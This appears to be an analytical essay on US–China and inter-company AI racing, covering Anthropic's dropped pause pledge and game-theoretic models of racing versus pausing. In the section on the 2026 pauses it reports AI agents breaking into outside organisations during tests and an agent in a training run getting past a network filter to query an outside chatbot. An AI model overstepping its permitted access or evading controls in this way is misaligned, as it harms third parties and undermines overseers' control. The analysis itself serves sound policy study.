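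Rivals may still share safety methods when it suits them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. No state would want a rival to lose control of its AI either. Sharing would be harder with AI, though, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and a better weapon.

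Competition may also discourage governments from regulating, as Anthropic argued in *2028*. When Anthropic announced its new policy, it said that American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level. Anthropic has its own interests, but politicians such as the Speaker of the House say much the same in public.

It is harder to tell how much of this reluctance comes from fear of China. A politician who dislikes regulation can cite China against a rule he would have opposed anyway. Sacks, for example, opposed safety rules but also wanted looser limits on chip sales to China. Competition with China has not made regulation impossible, since California and New York passed safety laws during it.

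### Fear of falling behind

A race could also lead to war. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower every other state, a nuclear-armed rival could see a project to build it as a threat to its survival and try to stop it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes how the rival might target data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The paper cites a war game about an AI race in which direct military conflict was a regular outcome for the states that fell behind. This is weak evidence about what governments would do, because players don't face the consequences of starting a war.

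Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that a state would attack first. They say leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a strike might not destroy the programme. They also find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They make an exception for a visible burst of recursive self-improvement, when a leader might decide that waiting was more dangerous than attacking. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

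War could also start by mistake. AI might help a country locate its rival's missile launchers and submarines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a nuclear power might keep its weapons ready to fire at short notice if it merely believed a rival could do this. Officials would then have less time to tell a false alarm from an attack, or to use a hotline. A state that was falling behind might even automate the decision to launch. Rendall and colleagues see a precedent for this in the Soviet "dead hand" system.

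### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Most of this is reasoning about what competition could do. The best-documented case of a company citing competition as a reason for relaxing a safety commitment involves Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

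Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

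The new policy lists the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do and, separately, those it thinks the whole industry needs. The second list can be much stricter. For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, Anthropic thinks a developer should have to make a strong case that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise governments on the most likely threats. Anthropic also says it will aim for the stricter list if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Governments could make similar conditional pledges.

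Anthropic also required itself to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, to let outside experts review the report. The public will learn more from these reports, but they do not stop a company from training a model. Anthropic had published four further versions of the policy by July 8. A company can rewrite its own rules whenever it likes, so a rival has little reason to slow down because of them.

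Kaplan's remark makes the cause sound simpler than it was. In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

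A company without rivals would still have faced the first and third of these problems. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". It had not lost ground by pausing, so it was acting on a prediction about competition. The change also left Anthropic freer to release profitable models. Competitive pressure is a more flattering explanation for a company to give than profit, and the two are nearly impossible to separate here.

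Competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own in 2023. It also found that it could introduce stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in 2025 at a reasonable cost. Yet all three companies later weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Companies seem willing to match each other's safeguards while these are cheap, but keeping a promise to pause costs much more because the company may lose its place in the market.

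### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Within about six months of that change, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work anyway. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

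In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set.

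These pauses are evidence against the claim that a company in a race can never stop. OpenAI gave up a planned release although no law or treaty forced it to and its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Opus 5.5 that same week in September.

The pauses are weaker evidence that companies will stop when it matters most. Each came after models had already misbehaved in ways that outsiders could see or that staff had caught during training or testing. The summer pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work, and the companies decided when to resume. A company also has selfish reasons to stop after its agents break into someone else's systems, since it may face lawsuits, investigations and nervous investors. The pledge that Anthropic dropped would have applied before any harm occurred, which is most important if the first serious failure is irreversible.

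Neither the dropped pledge nor the pauses can show how much difference competition made, because nobody knows what the same companies would have done without rivals. OpenAI might have paused for much longer, or its engineers might never have needed to pause. Dropping a pledge is compatible with pausing, because pressure from rivals can make a company unwilling to promise in advance that it will stop without making it ignore an accident.

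### Chinese or American rivals

The direct pressure on Anthropic seems to have come mostly from other American companies. The introduction to its revised policy mentions "other AI developers" without singling out China. Its closest competitors at the frontier are OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while Chinese models are further behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. American regulators could restrain Anthropic's American rivals but have no such power over Chinese companies.

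Competition with China probably weakens safety more by influencing lawmakers in Washington than by directly influencing American laboratories. If Congress required every American laboratory to pause at the same danger threshold, none would lose ground to another by obeying. Fear of China is one of the main arguments against such a law, so it helps keep the domestic race going even if no executive considers DeepSeek when setting a release date. The evidence for this indirect effect is mostly politicians' statements, and some of those politicians would oppose the law for other reasons.

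Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. They find no clear public sign of it, and they note that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race comes from American technology companies. Anthropic counters that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips and is determined to lead. Both can be right, because a government can spend heavily on useful AI without aiming for superintelligence. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, American talk of a race could persuade Beijing to start one.

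### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

The simplest case against racing is Tegmark's reply to Amodei that nobody wins a race without knowing how to control the result. If people lose control of a superintelligent system, whether it was built in California or Beijing would make no difference to Americans' freedom.

Katzke and Futerman turn this into a fuller argument by granting the racers' own assumptions. They suppose that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A country would then have to get past three obstacles to win:

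1. It would have to finish the project without provoking a war.
2. It would have to keep control of a system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power. Losing control of such a system would be a catastrophe by definition. It would also be more likely, because only very rapid progress could put one state so far ahead, and rapid progress leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.
3. It would have to stop the few people in charge of the system from using it to take over their own country.

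This argument is strongest against people who make the largest claims about superintelligence, because the more power it would bring, the worse it would be to lose control of it. Much of the argument doesn't apply to someone who expects AI to bring a large but ordinary advantage, like better aircraft or faster economic growth, but that person also has less reason to race.

Racing can still be rational under this argument, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would be a disaster. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build, even though doing so risks everyone's survival.

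They respond by questioning the 20 percent. If China faces the same dangers, it too would prefer that nobody build the system, and it might hold back if it could check that the United States was holding back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no real rival is certain to. In 2025 they listed signs that a true race had not begun. Governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published the weights of many of their best models. The last sign has since weakened, because Chinese laboratories now publish fewer of their best models. The October 2026 paper on the triple risk reaches a similar conclusion, but two of its three authors also wrote the 2025 paper, so it is not independent support.

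Their case is weakest on whether China would hold back. Beijing rejected the American companies' proposed slowdown, but that does not settle the question because the proposal did not offer equal restraint.

### Whether a larger lead would help

Supporters of the leadership-first view can accept most of these dangers and treat them as reasons to lead. Anthropic blames rushed releases on close competition, so it proposes a longer lead. It also objects to the word "race" because there is no finish line at which one side wins for good.

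Katzke and Futerman think this remedy fails because a rival may attack while it still can if the leader pulls far enough ahead to have time for safety. A rival that believes it can still win has less reason to attack, but the race is then too close for the leader to spare that time. Spies could also erase the lead by stealing the leader's models, and a rival that cannot steal them may turn to force.

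This trap works only if a large lead also threatens the rival's survival. A lead of a year or two may fall well short of that, and the rival could find it unwelcome but bearable, especially if it still had a nuclear deterrent. Anthropic can therefore escape the trap, but a lead too small to frighten China into attacking is also too small to guarantee democracies the dominance Amodei has described. People who promise both breathing room and decisive military superiority need to explain why China would wait for democracies to gain that superiority.

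Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner, who made the best-known case for using a lead in AI to improve safety, assumed the American government would want to use it that way. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people want.

Whether a lead should come first also depends on how a country gets it. It can make its own companies go faster, which shortens testing and takes effort away from safety. Or it can slow the follower, for example by denying it chips, without speeding up development at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count both as racing, but most of the dangers they describe come from speed. Export controls avoid much of that danger, but they still make the follower more fearful and less willing to cooperate, and they may leave its laboratories with fewer chips for safety tests. On safety grounds, the case for combining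 controls with slower development at home is therefore stronger than the case for combining them with faster development.

### Weighing the two risks

Deciding whether to race means comparing a danger that racing may reduce with one that it may increase. Let *f* be the fall in the chance of an authoritarian lead that racing brings about, and *T* the harm such a lead would do. Let *r* be the rise in the chance of losing control, and *C* the harm of that. Racing is justified only if

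*f* × *T* > *r* × *C*.

Suppose an authoritarian lead would be half as bad as losing control of AI, and racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing control. Racing must then cut the chance of an authoritarian lead by more than 10 points to reduce expected harm overall. This threshold depends heavily on how the two harms compare, as the table shows for the same 5 points of added risk. All of these numbers are illustrative.

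| Harm of an authoritarian lead, compared with losing control | Cut in the chance of an authoritarian lead that would justify racing |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | More than 5 points |
| Half as bad | More than 10 points |
| One fifth as bad | More than 25 points |
| One twentieth as bad | More than 100 points, which is impossible |

People who expect an AI-enabled dictatorship to last forever will be near the top of the table, while those who expect it to fall within a century and think losing control would mean extinction will be near the bottom and should almost never want to race.

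The calculation leaves out the risk of war. If racing also adds one point to the chance of a nuclear war, and such a war would be as bad as an authoritarian lead, the cut needed in the second row rises from 10 points to 11. The calculation also leaves out a possible benefit of speed, which is getting cures and economic growth sooner.

Losing control counts as a harm whoever causes it. If democracies slow down and a Chinese laboratory with weaker safeguards builds the system first, *r* could be small or negative. In Katzke and Futerman's example, suppose that China would also lose control one time in ten, and that Chinese domination would be half as bad as losing control. The 20 percent chance that China builds the system then consists of 2 percentage points of lost control and 18 of domination, which together are as bad as 11 points of lost control. If the United States builds first, the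 harm is 10 points, so it should still build, but by a small margin. If American restraint made China hold back often enough to reduce the 20 percent to 15, the harm from waiting would drop to about 8 points, and the United States should wait.

Nobody can yet measure *f* or *r*. Each is the difference between two futures, and only one of them will happen. Estimates of the lead and of the follower's speed help a little with *f*, but they don't show what a government would do with a lead. There is even less evidence about *r*. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential threat or that it poses none. The incidents of 2026 show that agents will break rules to reach a goal, but not how likely people are to lose control permanently. Better data alone would not settle the ratio of *T*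 to *C*, which depends partly on how long a dictatorship would last and partly on values.

Some parts of *r* would be easier to track. Laboratories could publish how long testers had with each model before release, and what share of their staff and chips went to safety. These figures would show whether competition was reducing safety work from year to year, though they would not measure the chance of losing control.

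## When rivals race and when they hold back

Whether the United States should slow down depends partly on whether China would slow down too, and nobody can observe that in advance. Game theorists instead ask what each side would do if it pursued only its own interests. Their models can show which facts push rivals towards racing, and anyone who builds one has to state assumptions that political arguments usually leave out. The models can't measure how dangerous AI is or predict what Trump and Xi will decide.

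### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

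Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds safely, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

When capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the top two teams. Let Δ be the capability gap between them and *s* the leader's safety. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The follower therefore tries to overtake if

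*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking this, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, capped at 1. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20 percent.

Supporters of the leadership-first view can cite this result because a bigger gap makes the leader safer, and supporters of the coordination-first view can cite it because lower enmity does too. But a policy that changes one may change the other. If chip controls widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

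Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity, but their derivation shows that only the follower's matters here, because the follower decides whether to overtake. If America leads, its safety is limited by how much China fears an American victory, not by how much Americans fear a Chinese one. On this model, Americans who promise decisive military superiority over China make their own laboratories less safe if Beijing believes them.

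The payoffs also indicate who would sign an agreement. Suppose both teams could bind themselves to complete safety, with the leader staying ahead and winning. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.8 to 1 and the follower's from 0.6 to 0.75, so both should sign. At enmity 1, where a team thinks defeat is as bad as disaster, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 1, but the follower would get 0 either way, so a country with that view gains nothing from safety rules that keep it behind.

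Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. The table shows what their formulas give for two teams whose capabilities could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 47% |
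| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 23% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities have less reason to cut corners because they can't tell whether it would change the result. Among teams with low enmity, though, full information is safer than partial information, because a leader that knows it is far ahead doesn't need to take risks. More competitors also increase the risk when capabilities are public, and with five teams at enmity 1, the chance of disaster is 83 percent.

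The model's biggest simplification is that all teams choose once, at the same time. A team therefore can't notice a rival cutting corners and respond, or offer to be careful for as long as the rival is. In the model, someone always builds the AI, so no team can decide to stop.

### When a moratorium serves each state

Enmity in that model never exceeds 1, so a disaster is never worse than the worst defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this limit. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The players are two states, and each chooses to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of what it has built. Four quantities determine what the states do:

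- **The capability gap** between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage** (*W*), which runs from 0, when it makes no difference who wins safely, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control** (*C*), measured against the value of winning safely. A cost of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Uncertainty** about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The more there is, the less a lead or a sprint does to settle who wins.

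The table gives the payoffs for two evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the paper's units).

| Choices | Payoffs when losing control costs 1 | Payoffs when losing control costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| One races and the other pauses | 0.57 for the racer, 0.06 for the other | 0.33 for the racer, −0.19 for the other |
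| Both race | 0.28 each | −0.03 each |

At a cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since each state does better by racing whatever the other does. At a cost of 3, it is an assurance game. A state still does better by racing if the other races, but if the other pauses, it does better by pausing too, with a payoff of 0.50 instead of 0.33.

A state will match a rival's pause if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*p* / (1 − *s*) − 1,

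where *p* is its chance of losing if both states make the same choice, *s* is the safety of a racing state (0.85) and *B* is the boost from racing, which is 1 − *s* divided by the uncertainty. It will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)*p* / (1 − *s*) − 1.

With the table's numbers, the right-hand sides are about 5.2*p* − 1 and 19.7*p* − 1. For evenly matched states, *p* is 0.5, so a joint pause becomes stable at a cost of about 1.6, and each state would pause alone at about 8.9. A capability gap raises *p* for one state and lowers it for the other, which produces four kinds of outcome.

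| Capability gap | Both race ("Preemption") | Leader pauses, follower races ("Subversion") | Both pause or both race ("Trust") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cost below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause alone, since it would probably win anyway, but makes the follower less willing, because racing is its best chance of winning. Evenly matched states can therefore agree to pause when the harm from losing control is only 1.6, provided they trust each other. With a gap of 0.2, they will pause together only if the harm is above 3.6, but they don't need trust then because the leader would pause regardless.

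Lowering the winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain. If the advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a joint pause at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect. Some policies meant to protect a lead would make a pause harder to sustain. If a follower can copy the leader cheaply through distillation, coming second is less bad, so stopping distillation would increase the winner's advantage.

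Aditya Sinha applied the model to Amodei's pacing plan in The New Indian Express. He called the plan a case of Subversion, because Amodei assumes China will keep going while democracies slow down, and would use export controls to stop it from catching up. Sinha objects that Subversion ends when the follower becomes more worried about catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The equations support him on China's incentives, since a wider gap gives the follower more reason to sprint. But controls would make the sprint less likely to succeed. With the same numbers, a racing follower beats a paused leader 38 percent of the time at a gap of 0.2 and only 8 percent at 0.4. Controls might therefore make a lone American slowdown safer even if they made China less willing to join it.

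Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent risk after looking at surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Sinha mistakenly describes it as a survey median. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead, evenly matched states could sustain a joint pause only if they rated the harm from losing control at 2.9 or more, rather than 1.6. Anyone who thinks losing control would mean extinction would still rate the harm well above 2.9.

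A more serious problem is that a state that "pauses" in the model keeps working towards superintelligence, but with complete safety, and may still win. When both states pause, each has the same chance of winning as when both race, so the frontrunner keeps its advantage. The results therefore apply to equal restraint by both states, not to a deal that would end the frontrunner's lead.

Roussel and colleagues also think that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people see losing control as more harmful than they used to. They cite the 2023 pause letter, opinion polls, the Bletchley declaration and the new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, when the United States had a different president. Sinha reports that Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" in September 2026. Public opinion may eventually change what governments do, but the outcome in the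 model depends on how harmful the decision-makers themselves believe losing control would be.

### What beliefs about catastrophe do to the incentive to race

There is a simpler way to find out how worried a state must be before it would rather keep a joint pause than break it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two choices for a state whose rival is holding back. If it also holds back, nothing happens and it gets 0. If it builds, it either wins something worth *W* or, with probability *q*, causes a catastrophe that costs *D*. Building is the worse choice when

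*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If the catastrophe would be as bad as winning is good, *q* must be above 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if the catastrophe would be nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it would be 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out the harm of losing the race because a rival that holds back doesn't win. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore a reason to worry about whether China will keep to a pause, but not a reason to break one that China is keeping.

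*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) reaches a similar result in a model where one of two countries is sure to build AGI. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent, which adds 2 to its expected payoff. If the shared loss from accelerating is less than 2, both countries accelerate. If it is more, both countries staying careful and both accelerating are stable outcomes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to games between the United States and China could create conditions for cooperation.

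Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion, that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on the race. He compares deploying AGI first with letting a rival deploy it first. Suppose AGI is safe with probability π, the prize is worth *V*, a catastrophe costs *D* and deployment costs *I*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- **Deploying first:** π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
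- **Coming second:** −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term appears in both lines and cancels out, so a state deploys whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, no matter how large *D* is.

Tan's algebra is right, but it depends on his assumption that the race is already under way and somebody will deploy. In the models where a large catastrophe deters states, they can make the catastrophe less likely by holding back together. A politician who says that China will build superintelligence whatever America does has accepted Tan's assumption. Evidence about how bad a catastrophe would be should not change that politician's mind, but evidence that China might stop could.

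Fear of catastrophe can even speed up a race. If a state thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, it sees an extra benefit in deploying first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium is the harm from a catastrophe, *D*, multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the prize is good, and a state thinks its own AI would be safe 90 percent of the time and its rival's 80 percent. The premium then equals the value of the prize, so the state has about twice as much reason to go first. If both states think this way, greater fear makes both go faster, even though at most one of them can be right about whose AI is safer.

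The belief has some basis for the United States, since the best American laboratories are ahead of the Chinese ones on safety. But the premium depends on how safe a state's AI would be after a race. If hurrying lowered the American figure from 90 to 80 percent, the premium would disappear. In Tan's model, safety improves with time spent on research, so hurrying reduces the safety advantage that was supposed to justify it.

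### Pacing next to a rival that could race

In the models above, each side mostly makes a single choice. Amodei's pacing plan would instead have companies adjust their speed over years, each watching what the others do. Within two weeks of his essay, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh modelled this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms can each choose any speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A safety threshold, representing how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

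There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, a yearly rate of disaster that may increase the further it goes. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Firms value future profits less than present ones, with a discount rate of *r*.

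Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. They can race, or they can pace, which here means rising together at speed *g*. For a constant hazard *h*, the two options are worth the following multiples of a firm's current yearly profit:

- **Both pace forever:** 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))
- **Both race forever:** 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + *h*)

These are the usual formulas for valuing an income that grows each year. Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

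*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace *h* with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

If *g* = 0.5, α − β = 0.2 and *r* = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.10, or roughly a one in ten chance of disaster each year. Pacing is then worth 5, while racing is worth 4 at a hazard of 0.15 and about 6.7 at a hazard of 0.05, so both firms would rather race at the lower hazard.

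That choice could still be terrible for everyone else. A hazard of 0.05 a year means a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about any of the harm to others.

There is also an upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, which equals 0.20 when α is 0.4 and β is 0.2. The hazard then falls into one of three regions.

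| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing, but not permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.20 | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

The firms most need to coordinate in the middle region. At a hazard of 0.15, both prefer pacing together (5) to racing together (4), yet racing can continue indefinitely. If only one firm slows down, it falls behind and loses profits, while the hazard stays the same. Two chief executives said something close to this in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed but said it would be very hard to enforce.

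Above 0.20, the hazard is high enough that a firm with a lead gains by slowing to the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows, because the leader's own speed determines the danger as long as it stays ahead. Always racing is therefore no longer in the leader's interest, although the firms may still race from some starting points, such as when safety is very far behind.

How far behind safety has fallen also matters at lower hazards. If capabilities are already above the threshold, the firms must pause and remain exposed to the hazard until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.15, with the same numbers, pausing is worthwhile only if catching up takes less than about a year. If it would take longer, two firms that would have paced from the start will race instead. Faster safety research makes pacing easier. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.04 and 0.08, so firms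 facing a hazard of 0.05 could sustain pacing.

### What the leader gives up

Firms are rarely equally advanced. In the cooperative arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader slows down or stops to let it. Then they pace together. The leader accepts losing its lead only if the hazard is high enough. The table uses the same numbers as before and a leader that starts at the safety threshold. It gives the lead in months of progress at full speed.

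| Lead | Yearly hazard above which the leader lets the follower catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| 7 months | 0.12 |
| 12 months | 0.14 |
| 24 months | 0.16 |

A bigger lead therefore makes the leader less willing to share the frontier. The differences are modest with these numbers, though. A leader that put the probability of disaster at 0.20 or more would give up a lead of any length.

An earlier model by the same economists suggests that how firms stop also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and existing technology is safe but further development is dangerous. If both firms can see each other perfectly, they always stop, though late, by the time the hazard equals the extra profit from continuing. For instance, if another year of development would raise a firm's profit by 20 percent, it keeps going until the hazard reaches about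 20 percent a year.

In that model, when a firm stops for good, its rival is left in sole control of the danger and then stops for its own sake. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that has paused can start again tomorrow, so its rival has less reason to follow. The same may be true of companies that promise a two-week pause. Stopping in a way that is costly to reverse, such as by dismantling a data centre, would give a rival more reason to stop too.

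### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a firm's progress only after a fixed lag. Each firm paces as long as its rival appears to be pacing, and races forever once it sees that the rival has started racing. This threat is credible because racing would then be each firm's best reply to the other. But a firm that starts racing first can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even after the rival starts racing.

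The more dangerous racing is, the longer a lag the firms can tolerate. With the numbers used above, pacing holds with a lag of up to about six months at a hazard of 0.11, about 13 months at 0.12 and about three years at 0.15. At 0.20 or more it holds with any lag, because racing in secret would be too dangerous for the cheater. So secrecy is most likely to undermine pacing when the firms are only just worried enough to cooperate.

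In this version of the model, only released AI systems can cause a disaster. That is too optimistic, because OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack during a test. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, a secret sprint puts both sides at risk before anyone can detect it. That should make cheating less attractive to a firm that understands the danger, but more harmful to everyone if the firm cheats anyway.

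These findings seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information can make a race riskier, but the effect depends on what the rivals learn and whether they can act on it. A leader who knows that a competitor is close behind is tempted to cut corners, while rivals who can see each other keeping to an agreed speed can both stay at that speed. An arrangement that revealed only whether each side was complying would avoid some of the danger, though in practice it is hard to check compliance without also learning about a rival's progress.

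Even knowing more about a rival's compliance can do harm. *Racing to Ruin* also covers firms that suspect their rival may be the type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster, and faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may choose to wait and see, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough.

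### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-maximising firms and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. The basic structure carries over because a disaster would hurt both countries, the more advanced one largely determines the risk, and each can respond to what the other does.

Governments have more to lose than firms. In these models, a company can lose at most its future profits, while a government is also responsible for its citizens' lives. That should make it easier for states to hold back. But the prize may also be larger for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A government that sees AGI as the key to world power may behave the same way.

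States also care more than firms about relative position, and the models differ on the effect of this. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more hostility always means less safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a higher β, the harm done by a rival's progress, can represent stronger rivalry. If β rises from 0.2 to 0.35 while α stays at 0.4, the lower cutoff falls from 0.10 to 0.025 and the upper one stays at 0.20. Bitter rivals gain little from racing together, since each one's progress mostly cancels the other's, so they have more to gain from pacing. Rivalry between states would then make an agreement more valuable, but it would be no easier to trust, because racing remains possible at every hazard up to 0.20.

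None of the models accounts for what kind of government wins. One could add this by giving the two sides different payoffs, so that an American who expects a Chinese victory to mean permanent dictatorship has very high enmity. A Chinese official may feel just as strongly about American domination. Supporters of the leadership-first view would say that only the American fear is justified, and they may be right, but a frightened follower cuts its safety whether or not its fear is justified.

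The models that deal with states also leave out domestic politics. They treat each country as one player, which omits rivalry among American companies and disputes in Congress. A president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about a hazard that builds up over ten. Roussel and colleagues list these "nested games" among the limits of their work.

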